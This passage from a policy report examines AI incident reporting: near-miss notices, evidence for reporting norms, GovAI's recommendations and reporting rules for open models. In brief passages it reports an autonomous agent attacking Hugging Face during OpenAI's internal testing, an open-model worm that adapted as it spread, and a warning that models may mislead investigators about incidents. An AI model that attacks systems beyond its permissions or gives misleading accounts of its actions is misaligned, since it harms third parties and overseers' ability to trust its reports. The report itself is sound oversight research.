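The second notice gives an engineer enough information to update their trust. The agent got 31 of 6,200 of these changes wrong (0.5%), the reviewers missed 12 of those 31 errors (39%), and luck prevented harm in nine of those 12 cases. The error went unnoticed for up to 59 days, which an engineer couldn't tell from the 90-minute figure. Two errors in 200 are also no evidence that the newer version is better at this task.

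The notice is more alarming than the first, and probably should be. It doesn't name the shops or the reviewers who approved the 12 bad changes, so they risk less by helping with the investigation.

### How good is the evidence for each norm?

| Norm | Best evidence | Direct or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Report near-misses as well as harm | Long use in aviation and nuclear power; airlines learned from some kinds | Direct in other industries, inferred for AI |
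| Say whether a barrier or luck prevented harm | People misread lucky escapes; combined counts can mislead | Inferred |
| Describe what almost happened | Experiments on hurricanes and similar hazards | Direct for hazards, inferred for AI |
| Give the number of uses | Arithmetic; California's disengagement reports | Inferred, but hard to dispute |
| Give separate dates | Misleading accounts of the 2026 incidents | Inferred |
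| Name the model version | Error rates change between versions | Inferred |
| Send findings to operators | Hospital survey; experiment with an AI assistant | Partly direct |
| Protect candid reporters | Danish air traffic control; ASRS | Direct for individuals, inferred for companies |

None of this evidence comes from operators reading notices about the AI agents they supervise. A developer could collect such evidence cheaply by randomly sending each customer one of two versions of a notice, then measuring how many of the agent's next changes each group opens and how many planted errors it catches.

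### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI published seven recommendations for governments:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
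6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first and sixth practices have the most support from other industries, although the protections in aviation's ASRS apply to voluntary reports. GovAI proposes combining mandatory reporting with a safe harbour, which is closer to the Danish law than to ASRS.

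The breach of Hugging Face illustrates the second and fourth. It happened during OpenAI's internal testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that governments need better rules on sharing information in that setting. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn that OpenAI's agents were responsible until OpenAI disclosed it five days later. If OpenAI had kept quiet, operators of its other agents might never have known that the incident was relevant to them.

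Rules on which data to keep matter because companies can take months to detect an incident. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it could not have found its January incident in August. But transcripts can contain customers' private data, so a rule to keep everything would create a privacy risk that a rule covering only internal tests would mostly avoid.

None of the seven headline recommendations includes reporting the number of uses, and the last one covers lessons for the industry, not for the people who supervise its agents. A government could adopt all seven and still leave the engineer at the online shop uninformed.

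### Open models and agents

The developer of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, may never see how people use it or what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore call for everyone involved in deploying a system to report incidents. They object that coverage under New York's RAISE Act depends partly on how much computation was used to train a model, because such thresholds can't account for AI agents. They argue that a better test would be based on how autonomous the system is, where it operates and what tools it can use.

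They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which openly available models running on ordinary local machines powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A reporting law limited to the largest models could miss an incident like this.

Some threshold is still necessary, or every hobbyist with an agent would have to file reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts that thresholds are imperfect and mentions the number of users as an alternative to computation. A voluntary system for near-misses could avoid much of this problem. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public.

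Matias and Zhang also want reporting to be less burdensome and rules on conflicts of interest to be clear. New York's law, they argue, gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, so an agent's own account of an incident may be unreliable. Investigators would need logs the agent can't alter.

Reports from operators would probably add a lot to what automatic monitoring finds. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up channels for receiving reports from outsiders. But an engineer at a small shop is unlikely to use one if it takes an hour to fill in a form about an error that did no harm.

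When several groups report, the same incident will often appear more than once. These duplicates can add detail. Wei and Heim note that reports from air traffic staff added details to another 7% of the wildlife collisions in the FAA's database. Duplicates can also help to estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. Suppose operators report 60 incidents, hosting companies report 50, and 30 appear in both sets. The operators have reported 60% of the incidents known to the hosting companies (30 out of 50). If they report the same share of all incidents, the total is about 100 (60/0.6). Together the two groups have reported 80, so about 20 are missing. The true total is probably higher, because both groups are more likely to report obvious incidents and both may miss silent errors.
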